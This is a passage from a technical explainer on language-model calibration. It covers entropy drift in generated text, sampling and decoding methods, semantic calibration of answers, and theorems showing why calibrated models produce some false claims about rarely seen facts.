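If the excess is $\varepsilon$ per token, Pinsker's inequality bounds the average total variation distance over a stretch of $k$ tokens, which is the largest error in the probability of any event there, by $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.07 for one token, 0.22 for ten and 0.71 for a hundred. From 200 tokens on, it is 1 or more and therefore uninformative, because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

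Cao and Vempala apply the same bound to a more practical case, in which a model is given the beginning of a human document and writes the next $k$ tokens. For any yes/no test, such as whether the grammar is correct, the pass rate of the model's continuation differs from that of the human continuation by at most $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$ on average, regardless of the document's length.

They also prove that training can make this difference small even if nobody knows the test. Suppose the model's continuations fail a test more often than human ones do, by a margin $a$. Multiplying the probability of each failing continuation by $e^{-a}$ and rescaling lowers the log loss by at least $a^2/(4k)$ per token. In the two-token example, the test "both tokens are the same" has a margin of 0.2. The reweighting raises the model's probability of passing from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the loss by 0.035 nats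 per text.

A slightly larger network could contain a small test and do this reweighting itself. So if the best network of the larger size has almost the same loss as the best one of the smaller size, no small test can tell the smaller network's text from human text much better than chance.

The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, an older architecture, and assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss for its size. The network's size grows only moderately with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially. Some such growth in running time seems hard to avoid, because in the factoring example a tiny test can check an answer by multiplying two numbers, while a model that passes has to find the factors.

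### Human contexts and the model's own

The per-token excess is an average over human contexts, but during generation the context consists more and more of the model's own output.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, describe an extreme case in which a model generates words from the true distribution but, at each step, has a probability of $1/T$ of switching permanently to words chosen uniformly at random, where $T$ is the length of the text. With $T$ = 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the model's forecasts on human text are almost exactly the true probabilities times 0.999. Its excess loss is about 0.001 nats per word, and its calibration error is at most 0.1 percentage points, lower than any error Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reported for Pythia and Qwen models. But 63% of the texts it generates switch to random words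 before the end, and about 37% of all generated words are random.

One way to detect such a failure is to compare the model's log loss on human text with its log loss on text it generated itself. The average loss on its own text is the model's entropy. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\ln q(x)\right]}_{\text{entropy of the model}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^*}\left[-\ln q(x)\right]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

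If human text has an entropy of 2.5 nats per word, the model that switches to gibberish has a log loss of 2.5 on human text and about 5.6 on text it generates.

A model with the true probabilities is always entropy calibrated, but so are some models with the wrong ones. The two-token model has an average loss of 1.304 nats on both its own texts and human ones, although it gets every text's probability wrong. Entropy calibration only requires these two averages to match. A model that writes gibberish half the time and endless repetition the other half can therefore be entropy calibrated too, if its high losses on gibberish and low losses on repetition have the same average as its losses on human texts.

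Braverman et al. also bounded the gap between the two sides. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between the model and the training distribution, and the log loss of a text is bounded if the model gives every text some minimum probability. The gap per word is then at most about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon T}\,\ln M$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss per word, $T$ is the number of words and $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. For 1,000 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is 48 nats, which is useless because the entropy per word can't exceed $\ln M$, or 10.8 nats. Even an excess loss of 0.00001 would allow a gap of 1.5 nats. The gibberish example shows that the bound can't be improved much in general.

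In 2019, Braverman and colleagues started more than 500 generations from human text and measured perplexity at the 700th word. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text, an increase in loss of almost 1 nat. The three other models they tested also had higher perplexity on their own text, with the smallest increase being from 28.1 to 34.7.

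### Newer and larger models

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the problem goes away as models get larger. They used 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit forum and solutions to programming problems. For 5,000 examples per dataset, each model got 128 tokens of human text (plus the writing prompt or the problem, where there was one) and wrote up to 1,024 more.

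On human text, the log loss stayed about constant or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end. On generated text, the entropy per token started close to the log loss and then rose for every model family and dataset. On Wikipedia text and stories, it rose about as fast for large models as for small ones, but on code it rose less for the larger models.

They fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and log loss as a function of the number of parameters. An exponent of −1 would mean that a model ten times larger has a tenth of the gap, and an exponent of 0 would mean that size makes no difference.

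| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |
| Predicted from word frequencies | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

Making a model ten times larger removes only about a quarter of the error with an exponent of −0.13, but more than half with −0.35. The researchers suspect that the newer families do better because of their training data, especially a late stage of training on better and less varied text. This is hard to check because only Pythia's training details are public.

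The drift seems too consistent to be an artefact, but the sizes of the errors may be slightly off. The researchers generated text with the full models but computed its log probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter. This mismatch slightly increases the measured entropy.

Some of these models also gave well-calibrated next-token probabilities on recent web pages. The two results are consistent because that test used only human-written contexts. Mikhaylovskiy found that the best-fitting temperatures for human text are near 1, and he takes this as empirical support for training on cross-entropy. The finding does support it, but the evidence doesn't cover contexts that the model wrote.

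*When Less is More* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text, sorts the tokens of each text into ten groups by the entropy of the model's forecast and compares the average entropy in each group with the average loss. In human-written text, loss rose by 0.97 nats for each extra nat of entropy, so the forecasts were about as uncertain as they should have been. Loss rose less steeply in AI-generated text, which the paper interprets as worse calibration of the models that wrote it. That interpretation is doubtful where Falcon-7B, an open model, scored its own text, because a model's average loss on its own samples equals its entropy in every context. The smaller increase there probably comes from the way the text was sampled or from scoring it without its prompt.

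### Rare tokens

Cao and colleagues got the predictions in the table's last row from a simple model of how generation goes wrong. They imagine a language model that counts the tokens in its training data and generates tokens at random according to those counts. It works normally as long as every token in the context occurred at least twice in training. Once it generates a token that occurred only once, the entropy of everything after that is higher by a fixed amount.

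If the chance of derailing at each step is small, the average entropy rises in a straight line, with a slope proportional to that chance. It is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occurred exactly once. In natural language, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, where $i$ is its rank, so with $\alpha = 1$ the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first. For such a distribution and $m$ training tokens, the share of once-seen tokens is about

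$$C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $C_\alpha$ doesn't depend on $m$. For code, the researchers measured an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which makes the exponent −0.33. Ten times as much data more than halves the share of once-seen tokens. For stories, $\alpha$ is 1.11 and the exponent −0.10, so the same increase lowers the share by only a fifth, because more data keeps bringing in new rare words. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

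Real models don't work by counting words, but the researchers argue that ideas and facts may be distributed in the same way, so that a larger corpus always contains new ones that appear only once. The prediction fits the measurements fairly well, but there are only three datasets, and prose and code differ in many ways besides word frequencies. The formula also assumes an $\alpha$ above 1, while Wikipedia's is 0.92, so the +0.09 is an extrapolation. Cao and colleagues say that more datasets are needed to establish the relationship.

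### The most probable text and a typical one

Generating the most probable text avoids unlikely tokens, but the result doesn't look like a good sample. Ahmed and Singh (2026) explain why with a biased coin in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*. If heads has a probability of 70%, the most probable sequence of 20 tosses is 20 heads, with a probability of 0.08%. Any single sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less probable, but there are 38,760 of them, so together they come up 19% of the time. The probability of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads is 53%.

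For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a run of 20 heads has a log loss of 0.36 nats per toss, while the coin's entropy is 0.61 nats. Long sequences of tosses nearly always have a loss per toss close to the entropy, and information theorists call these sequences the typical set. A language model is entropy calibrated if human text is, on average, as surprising to it as its own typical output.

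Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts that Qwen2.5-14B had written by their loss per token. The excerpts with the lowest loss included a long list of tropical storms and what looks like a memorised Wikipedia article about an episode of *The Office*. Those around 2.5 nats read more or less like normal articles, and those above about 5 nats were incoherent. MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text, was also lower at both extremes of loss.

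### The price of truncated sampling

Developers deal with the drift by making unlikely tokens less likely, with a temperature below 1, or impossible, by removing them before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and min-p sampling drops all tokens whose probability is below a certain fraction of the top token's.

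Sampling methods such as temperature scaling and top-p change a forecast that was roughly right for human-written contexts. Suppose a model correctly gives "sofa", "mat" and "roof" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.8 changes them to about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The entropy of the forecast falls from 0.802 to 0.677 nats, but its expected log loss rises from 0.802 to 0.816 nats. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ removes "roof", so the log loss is infinite whenever "roof" comes next, which is one time in ten.

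Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, because a model with a low loss has to give a reasonable probability to everything people write. They ran their models at temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and each reduction lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. Entropy and log loss matched at a similar temperature for small and large models, as one would expect if the models drift at the same rate.

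Instruction tuning had the same two effects in most families, and the entropy of the largest tuned models was too low. Llama 3 was an exception, which the researchers attributed to a possible problem with its tokenizer settings. These effects of tuning explain how chat assistants can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift.

### Removing the drift without raising the loss

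In theory, a model doesn't have to pay this price. Braverman and colleagues proposed applying the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens:

$$q_\alpha(\text{text}) = \frac{q(\text{text})^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. Choose the $\alpha$ with the lowest expected log loss on human text. Since $\alpha = 0$ is the original model, the loss can't go up. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, and this slope is the difference between the average of $\ln q$ over texts from $q_\alpha$ and its average over human texts. The log loss under $q_\alpha$ is just $-(1+\alpha)\ln q + \ln Z_\alpha$, so its average is also the same for both, which makes $q_\alpha$ entropy calibrated.

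Single-token temperature can't adjust the probabilities of whole texts in this way, because its effect on a token depends only on how likely that token is, not on the texts that could follow it. On human-written contexts, the best single-token temperature is already close to 1. Applying temperature to whole texts requires the normalizing constant $Z_\alpha$, which is impossible to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts.

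Cao, Valiant and Liang found a way around the sum. It changes the probability of each candidate token $x$ at step $t$ to

$$\tilde q(x \mid c) \propto q(x \mid c)^{1+\alpha_t}\; e^{-\alpha_t H(c,\,x)}$$

where $H(c, x)$ is the entropy of everything the model would write after $x$. With a positive $\alpha_t$, a token becomes less likely if it tends to lead to incoherent text. The method starts with the last step, chooses the $\alpha_t$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text, and works backwards to the first.

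The proof of entropy calibration uses texts whose first $t$ tokens are human and whose remaining tokens come from the model. Going from $t = T$ to $t = 0$ replaces the human text with generated text one token at a time. The choice of $\alpha_t$ keeps the model's average log loss almost unchanged at each step, so the loss is almost the same for fully human and fully generated texts. The two losses differ by at most $2T\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error in predicting future entropy, plus a small term for not finding the exact minimum. The loss on human text is no higher than before calibration.

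The proof assumes that some efficient algorithm can learn to predict the future entropy with an error of at most $\delta$ on new text of the same kind. Cao and colleagues find this plausible because neural networks can learn almost anything given enough examples, and the model can generate the examples itself. Nobody has yet tested how accurate such predictions would be for long texts. The method also needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token, which means 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens. The researchers call the method impractical and offer it as evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

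Looking ahead only a few tokens takes much less computation. Braverman's team had already tried considering only the entropy of the next word, which lowered the perplexity of a small model's generated text by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh's method, EPIC, looks four tokens ahead. It first rules out candidates that could not be chosen even with the most favourable future entropy, and they estimate that this leaves only about four candidates per step that need the lookahead.

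For these short-sighted versions, fitting $\alpha$ on human text ensures that the log loss doesn't rise. But it matches the lookahead entropy only after a human context followed by one token from the model, so errors can still build up after that. The evidence that they don't is experimental. In Ahmed and Singh's tests, the entropy of text generated with EPIC was much closer to the log loss it should match than with top-k, top-p or min-p sampling.

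They also had ChatGPT-5 compare the quality of each method's text with that of min-p sampling. EPIC won 58% of the comparisons on stories and 56% on news summaries, while the best other methods won 54% and 52%. On school maths problems, EPIC got 85% right, compared with 79% for always taking the top token. That is probably a difference of only five problems, because all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/82, which suggests the test had 82 problems.

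## Are a base model's answers and claims calibrated?

"Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer to a question about the capital of Australia, so the probability a language model gives that answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Even if the model's next-token probabilities are calibrated, the probabilities they imply for events that depend on several tokens can be wrong, so the calibration of answers has to be checked separately. Whether an answer is true is another question, because log loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote.

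### One answer in many wordings

Suppose a model gives four possible replies these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.35 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 |
| Sydney | 0.30 |

The most likely text has a probability of 0.35, but the texts that answer Canberra have a combined probability of 0.70. A real model can word an answer in far more ways than anyone can list, so researchers estimate the combined probability by sampling. They run the model on the same question many times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, then group the replies by meaning and count each group. For the model in this example, about 35 of 50 replies would name Canberra, and the estimate would typically differ from 70% by 6 or 7 percentage points due to chance.

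Comparing the probabilities of single texts can lead to the wrong answer. If the model split the 0.35 into 0.20 for "Canberra" and 0.15 for "Canberra, of course", the likeliest text would be "Sydney", although the texts that answer Canberra would still have a total probability of 0.70.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in multiple-choice tests where the prompt leaves out the options and researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

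To correct for this, Holtzman's team divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity cancels. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on a common-sense test and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions, but it fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier science test. The ratio can only rank options, because it can exceed 1 and so isn't a probability that can be checked for calibration.

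According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), other wordings can't change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options are "Canberra" and "Sydney", the other wordings in the table have a total probability of 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, so they could change the choice.

### Multiple-choice questions

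Most of the problem disappears if the prompt labels the options with letters and the model replies with a letter. The answer is then a single token, so the calibration of answers reduces to next-token calibration on a particular kind of text.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that Google's T5 and similar models were not well calibrated, judged by the probabilities they gave to candidate answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with lettered options, testing four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection, as well as on logic puzzles and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in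 almost all cases, and adding five solved examples to the prompt also helped.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath's team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this. Comparing concrete options is apparently easier for the model than judging whether any of them is right. When the team instead showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false, the model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

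OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows a similar result in a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D closely matched the observed frequencies. They matched much less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that get high ratings. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same in tuned versions of their own models, where using the same temperature, 2.5, largely restored calibration on three tests.

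*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also reports that training after pretraining often makes models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that base models are generally calibrated on next tokens and that further training degrades this calibration.

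Even the answers to a yes/no question can have competing wordings. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 has one "Yes" token that begins a word and another that can appear anywhere. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, tested a chat version of the model and warn that the choice between such tokens can change the results significantly.

### Grouping replies by meaning

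For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues define a collapsing function $B$. It takes a question $c$ and a reply $z$ and returns a class, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all end up in the class "Paris". The probability of a class $k$ is

$$\pi(k \mid c) = \sum_{z:\, B(c,z) = k} q(z \mid c)$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the most likely class is correct on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level. This definition covers only the most likely class. With many possible answers, it is too much to expect all the class probabilities to be calibrated, and there is no efficient way to measure whether they are.

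Suppose the model that gives Canberra 70% is equally confident on many other questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. Its loss would fall if it made every wording of its top answer less likely on those questions. Multiplying the probabilities of the three Canberra replies by 0.643 and rescaling all four replies to sum to 1 gives 0.30, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.40, so Canberra's total is now 0.60.

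The change keeps the Canberra replies in the same proportions to one another. As with top tokens, it therefore affects only the yes/no part of the log loss, which here scores whether a reply gives the top answer. That part falls by 0.023 nats per question when the forecast moves from 70% to the observed 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general statement for any collapsing function. A model is perfectly calibrated on its top class if and only if reweighting that class by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence cannot lower the expected loss. This applies the post-processing theorem to answers instead of tokens. The result doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so one class could be all replies with an even number of letters.

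### Reweighting one token at a time

A language model can't adjust whole replies directly, because it only outputs next-token probabilities. To make Canberra less likely, it has to start with the first token. Let $g(c)$ be the probability that the model ends up with its top answer if it continues from the context $c$, and let $s$ be the factor applied to that answer. Adding up the reweighted probabilities of all replies that begin with $c$ and then $x$ gives the new next-token probability:

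$$\tilde q(x \mid c) = q(x \mid c)\, \frac{1 + (s-1)\, g(c, x)}{1 + (s-1)\, g(c)}$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.643 and $g$ is 0.7 before the first token, so the denominator is 0.75. The token "It's" always leads to Canberra, so its $g$ is 1 and its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.17. "Sydney" has a $g$ of 0 and rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

The network therefore needs its total confidence in the top answer before it has written anything, which determines $s$, and the probability that each possible beginning leads to that answer. Nakkiran's team proves that if both are available inside the network, a small circuit can do the rest. A network could plausibly compute both for a question about the capital of Australia. For a calculation that takes ten lines, however, the total confidence depends on reasoning that the model hasn't done yet.

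This leads to their main claim, that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. They prove that calibration is equivalent to there being no gain from reweighting, and that the reweighting is easy to represent. But a network may not learn an improvement that it could represent, and the claim depends on the assumption that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. The best support for this assumption is the theorem on multicalibration in large networks, but that theorem is about the best network of each size, not the one that training finds.

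### What Nakkiran and colleagues measured

The study ran over 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths problems (OpenMathInstruct), trivia (TriviaQA) and hard factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought (written-out reasoning before the answer). Each evaluation sampled 50 replies per question.

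For maths questions, a program could usually extract the final answer and compare it with the others. For other questions, another language model extracted the answers and decided which ones meant the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". The error measure was the average gap between confidence and accuracy, smoothed over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorted into bins.

Base models that replied directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases, with little difference between short replies and full sentences. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest. More accurate models weren't better calibrated, although Kadavath and colleagues found that they were on multiple-choice questions. The theory doesn't require accurate models to be better calibrated, since a small model that answers few questions correctly can still predict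 how its replies will be distributed.

With a chain of thought, the same base models became badly underconfident on the maths problems. For GSM8K, the most common final answer among 50 chains was nearly always correct, but it often appeared in far fewer than 50 of them. Occasional errors in long solutions can cause this. If a model makes an error at each of 20 steps with probability 2.5%, only about 60% of its chains are free of errors. The faulty chains end in many different wrong answers, so the right answer is still the most common, and confidence is about 60% while accuracy is close to 100%. The model's loss on correct solutions would fall if it wrote errors less often, but to shift probability between whole answers it would have to predict at the first word which final answer would be most common.

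Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version given supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which also minimises log loss, and a version that then received direct preference optimisation (DPO) as well. DPO trains on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and its objective isn't a proper scoring rule. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO version had also been through an extra round of training.

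The team tested the central condition with a probe. They added a small set of trainable weights to a base model and trained it to state immediately the answer that the original model would reach. The probe's excess loss is its log loss minus the entropy of the original model's answers, and it measures how badly the probe predicts those answers. Computing it doesn't require the correct answers. On GSM8K, with five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of reply, models with a small excess were also well calibrated. Only the chains of thought and the smallest model's full sentences had a large excess and poor calibration.

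That is only 15 points from one model family and one question set, and chains of thought differ from direct replies in other ways, such as length. The probe supports the explanation but can't rule out others. There is much broader evidence for the calibration of direct replies.

### Text and truth

These experiments score a model against answer keys, but pretraining scores it against text. If 30% of the documents that name Australia's capital in some context say "Sydney", a model that gives Sydney 30% there is calibrated to the text. If most documents repeat a misconception, the calibrated model gives it a high probability and is confidently wrong. The good results on trivia suggest that text resembling a quiz mostly contains correct answers.

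For this reason, Nakkiran's team expects that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, but Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it. The prompts may explain the difference, though neither team tested this. A question with lettered options probably comes from a test with an answer key, whereas the same question without options could appear on any page, including one whose author believes a common misconception about it.

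### Facts seen once

A calibrated model can also state falsehoods after training on error-free text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about people who appear several times.

We can estimate how often a new statement from the same distribution will be about someone who isn't in the corpus. We remove one of the 1,000 statements at random and check whether the person it describes appears in the remaining 999. The person is missing exactly when the removed statement was one of the 200, which happens 20% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953.

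A model with a low loss must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people who don't appear in its training data. It has no information about their birthdays, so its best forecast, ignoring leap years, is 1/365 for every date. These forecasts are calibrated because each date is correct about once in 365 times. But when the model generates text, it samples a date from the same forecast, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 19.9% of the birthdays it writes are false.

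The model could instead answer "I don't know", but log loss discourages this because people who write about somebody's birthday usually know it. When the text states the birthday, a model that puts 1/365 on each date has a loss of 5.9 nats. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and divides the rest evenly among the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They call a statement a hallucination if it is plausible but false. For a corpus of $n$ documents, they show that with a probability of at least 99%, and whatever the training algorithm,

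$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The "facts over falsehoods" term compares the number of true claims of some type with the number of plausible false ones. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one such claim.
- All claims in the training data are true.
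- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- The training data gives no clue about which unseen claims are true, so all of them are equally likely.

Calibration here applies to facts rather than tokens. If a calibrated model states certain facts with some probability, people state them about equally often. Kalai and Vempala illustrate why the distinction matters with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are calibrated on tokens but mostly write gibberish, so token calibration alone doesn't imply any particular rate of false claims.

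This bound gives no information for birthdays. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and subtracting it from 0.20 makes the bound negative. The bound is informative for claims with many more false variants, such as who ate what, where and when.

### From generating to recognising errors

Kalai and colleagues found a more general argument with a better bound, which compares writing text with judging it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. A judge sees a text that is, with equal probability, either a real one from the training distribution $p$ or a random member of $\mathcal{E}$, and has to tell which. Any language model $\hat p$ can act as the judge by accepting texts with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Let $A$ be the set of accepted texts and $m$ the judge's error rate. Since the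 judge fails on real texts outside $A$ and on errors inside $A$,

$$2m = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|\mathcal{E} \cap A|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Every error in $A$ has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the last term is at most $\hat p(\mathcal{E} \cap A)$, the probability that the model writes such an error. The other term is at most $\hat p(\text{not } A) + \delta$, where $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ is the measure of miscalibration from the rescaling argument. Outside $A$, each valid text has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so all of them together have at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of $\hat p(\text{not } A)$ is errors. Adding up gives

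$$\hat p(\mathcal{E}) \ge 2m - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

If there are many more possible errors than valid texts, a calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether texts are valid. The version for questions and answers is the same, except that it counts valid and wrong answers separately for each question.

In the birthday example, the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365 for a person not in its training data, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. When used to classify statements as true or false, it therefore rejects all true statements about these people, which make up 20% of true statements. It makes no other mistakes, so $m$ is 0.10. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The error rate is therefore at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − $\delta$, or about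 19% if $\delta$ is near zero.

Kalai's team summarises the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is an approximation for large corpora. In their theorem on arbitrary facts, the bound is lower by $(35 + 6 \ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ to allow for chance in the sample, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% minus $\delta$ with a million examples and 18% minus $\delta$ with 100 million. Kalai's team also gives an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 19.9% plus $13/\sqrt{N}$, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

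The judging argument also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and that of "He lost it and was completely out of" is "his mind". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it makes the same predictions for both prompts. If the prompts are equally common, its error rate is at least 50%.

### How far the bounds reach

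According to both papers, hallucinations are avoidable, although the title of the 2024 paper could suggest otherwise. A program that answered from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. It would model human text poorly, though, and its $\delta$ would be large. The theorems show that matching human text conflicts with avoiding false statements, and further training can make a model more truthful but less calibrated.

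People often blame false claims on next-word prediction, because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date, even if it doesn't know the right one. Kalai and colleagues reply that any distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-word predictions, so their bound holds for any model that fits the distribution, however it produces its words. This is statistically correct, but a real network may still begin sentences that it can't finish correctly because it can't compute far enough ahead.

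The theorem's assumptions are unrealistic, most obviously that the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data would only add to the model's errors, so the bound is conservative. This argument doesn't hold for every assumption. If unseen facts follow a pattern, a model can learn it and guess better than the theorem allows. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this, using the example of people who eat the same lunch every day.

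The theorems also do not apply equally to all facts. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a corpus, and so do most article titles, since authors and databases list them repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent article titles or get arithmetic wrong. Models have often invented references anyway, so the cause must be something else, perhaps limited capacity.

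The 20% figure for birthdays is an illustration, not a measurement. Counting the facts that appear only once in a web-scale corpus is difficult because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Removing duplicates, as developers usually do, can also leave a fact that appeared three times appearing only once. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration over facts may be intractable outside synthetic settings.

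The calibration that makes a model guess also makes its guesses easy to detect. If it gives every date a probability of 1/365, usually no date will appear more than twice among 50 sampled replies to the same question. Its semantic confidence would be about 4%, compared with nearly 100% for Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply alone looks like knowledge, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing.

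### Confidence in words

A model can also write "I'm 70% sure that it's Canberra". Log loss trains the model to predict how often people write "70%" in that context. If people who write "I'm 70% sure" are right only half of the time, a base model that imitates them perfectly will be as overconfident as they are. The probability the model assigns to the answer Canberra, summed over its wordings, is a different number, and it can be calibrated even when the stated 70% isn't.

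Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from a model, showed it to the same model and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence, so the model didn't have to state a number. Without solved examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated. On questions with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them. Judging its own answers was harder for a model than judging people's, possibly because a model tends to sample answers to which it assigns a high probability.

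They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers and trained an added output with log loss to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated. On a task where the model had to guess the last word of a passage, they were far too low. The Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Including that task and two others in the training reduced it to 0.108. The team had also considered having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain from adding examples to the prompt.

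*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites mixed findings on confidence stated in words. In work from 2023, instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. Work from 2024 found that stated confidence tended to be too high, possibly because the models imitate how people express uncertainty.

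## What happens in contexts unlike the training text?

People use language models on prompts that differ from the training text in style, language, date or purpose. Strict propriety guarantees little about such prompts, because the expected loss is an average over the contexts of the training distribution:

$$L(q) = \sum_c P(c) \left[-\sum_x p(x \mid c) \ln q(x \mid c)\right]$$

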